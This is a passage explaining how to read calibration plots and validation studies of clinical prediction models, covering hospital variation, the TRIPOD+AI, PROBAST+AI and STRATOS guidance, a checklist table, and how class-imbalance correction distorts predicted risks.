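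Some of this variation comes from differences between patients. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. Such a difference can disturb calibration even when nothing else changes. In the example of men and women, if 80% of a hospital's patients with a predicted risk of 10% were women, the event rate in that group would be 13%, and the same model would appear to underpredict.

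Measurement also varies. In another ovarian tumour study, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% across clinicians, partly because they defined it differently. More careful measurement can make calibration worse if the model was trained on careless measurements.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a hospital validate a model locally before adopting it, then monitor it over time. They argue that good results even in dozens of hospitals would be reassuring but would not guarantee good results in the next one.

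### What to ask of a published plot

Three documents with different purposes set out what a validation study should contain. TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, including the items on the event, period and patients mentioned earlier. Hoessly lists it among the guidelines that recommend or at least mention net benefit or decision curves.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It has 18 questions for studies that evaluate a model. One is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. A "no" is a warning that the assessor has to weigh, but it does not automatically mean a high risk of bias.

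The 2024 version of the STRATOS guidance warns against citing good discrimination and calibration as proof that a model can guide decisions. The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (December 2025), includes both the calibration plot and net benefit in its short list of essential measures. Of the 32 measures it covers, only 17 meet both of its criteria: the correct risks must give the best expected score, and the measure must either leave out the costs of wrong decisions or account for them properly.

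Together with the advice of Riley and colleagues, these documents suggest the following questions:

| Question | What a good paper includes | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the patients resemble mine? | New patients from a similar setting, with the same event and prediction period | Moons and colleagues |
| Are there enough events? | A justified sample size and a confidence interval around the curve | Moons and colleagues; Riley and colleagues |
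| Can I see the range where doctors decide? | A smoothed curve, undistorted axes and the distribution of predicted risks | Riley and colleagues |
| Does calibration hold in subgroups? | Separate results, with intervals, for important groups | Riley and colleagues |
| Does it hold across hospitals? | Results by hospital, or a prediction interval | Van Calster and colleagues |
| Do decisions improve? | Net benefit against treating everybody and nobody, at thresholds chosen beforehand | Riley and colleagues; Van Calster and colleagues |

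When an event is rare, some developers correct for "class imbalance" by discarding most of the patients without the event, so that the model learns from equal numbers with and without it. If 5% of patients have the event, they keep one in 19 of the others, which multiplies everyone's odds by 19. A patient with a real risk of 5% then gets a prediction of 50%. The points on a calibration plot could still lie perfectly on the diagonal if the plot were drawn from similarly thinned data, so PROBAST+AI adds a question about whether the researchers evaluated the model in data without the correction.
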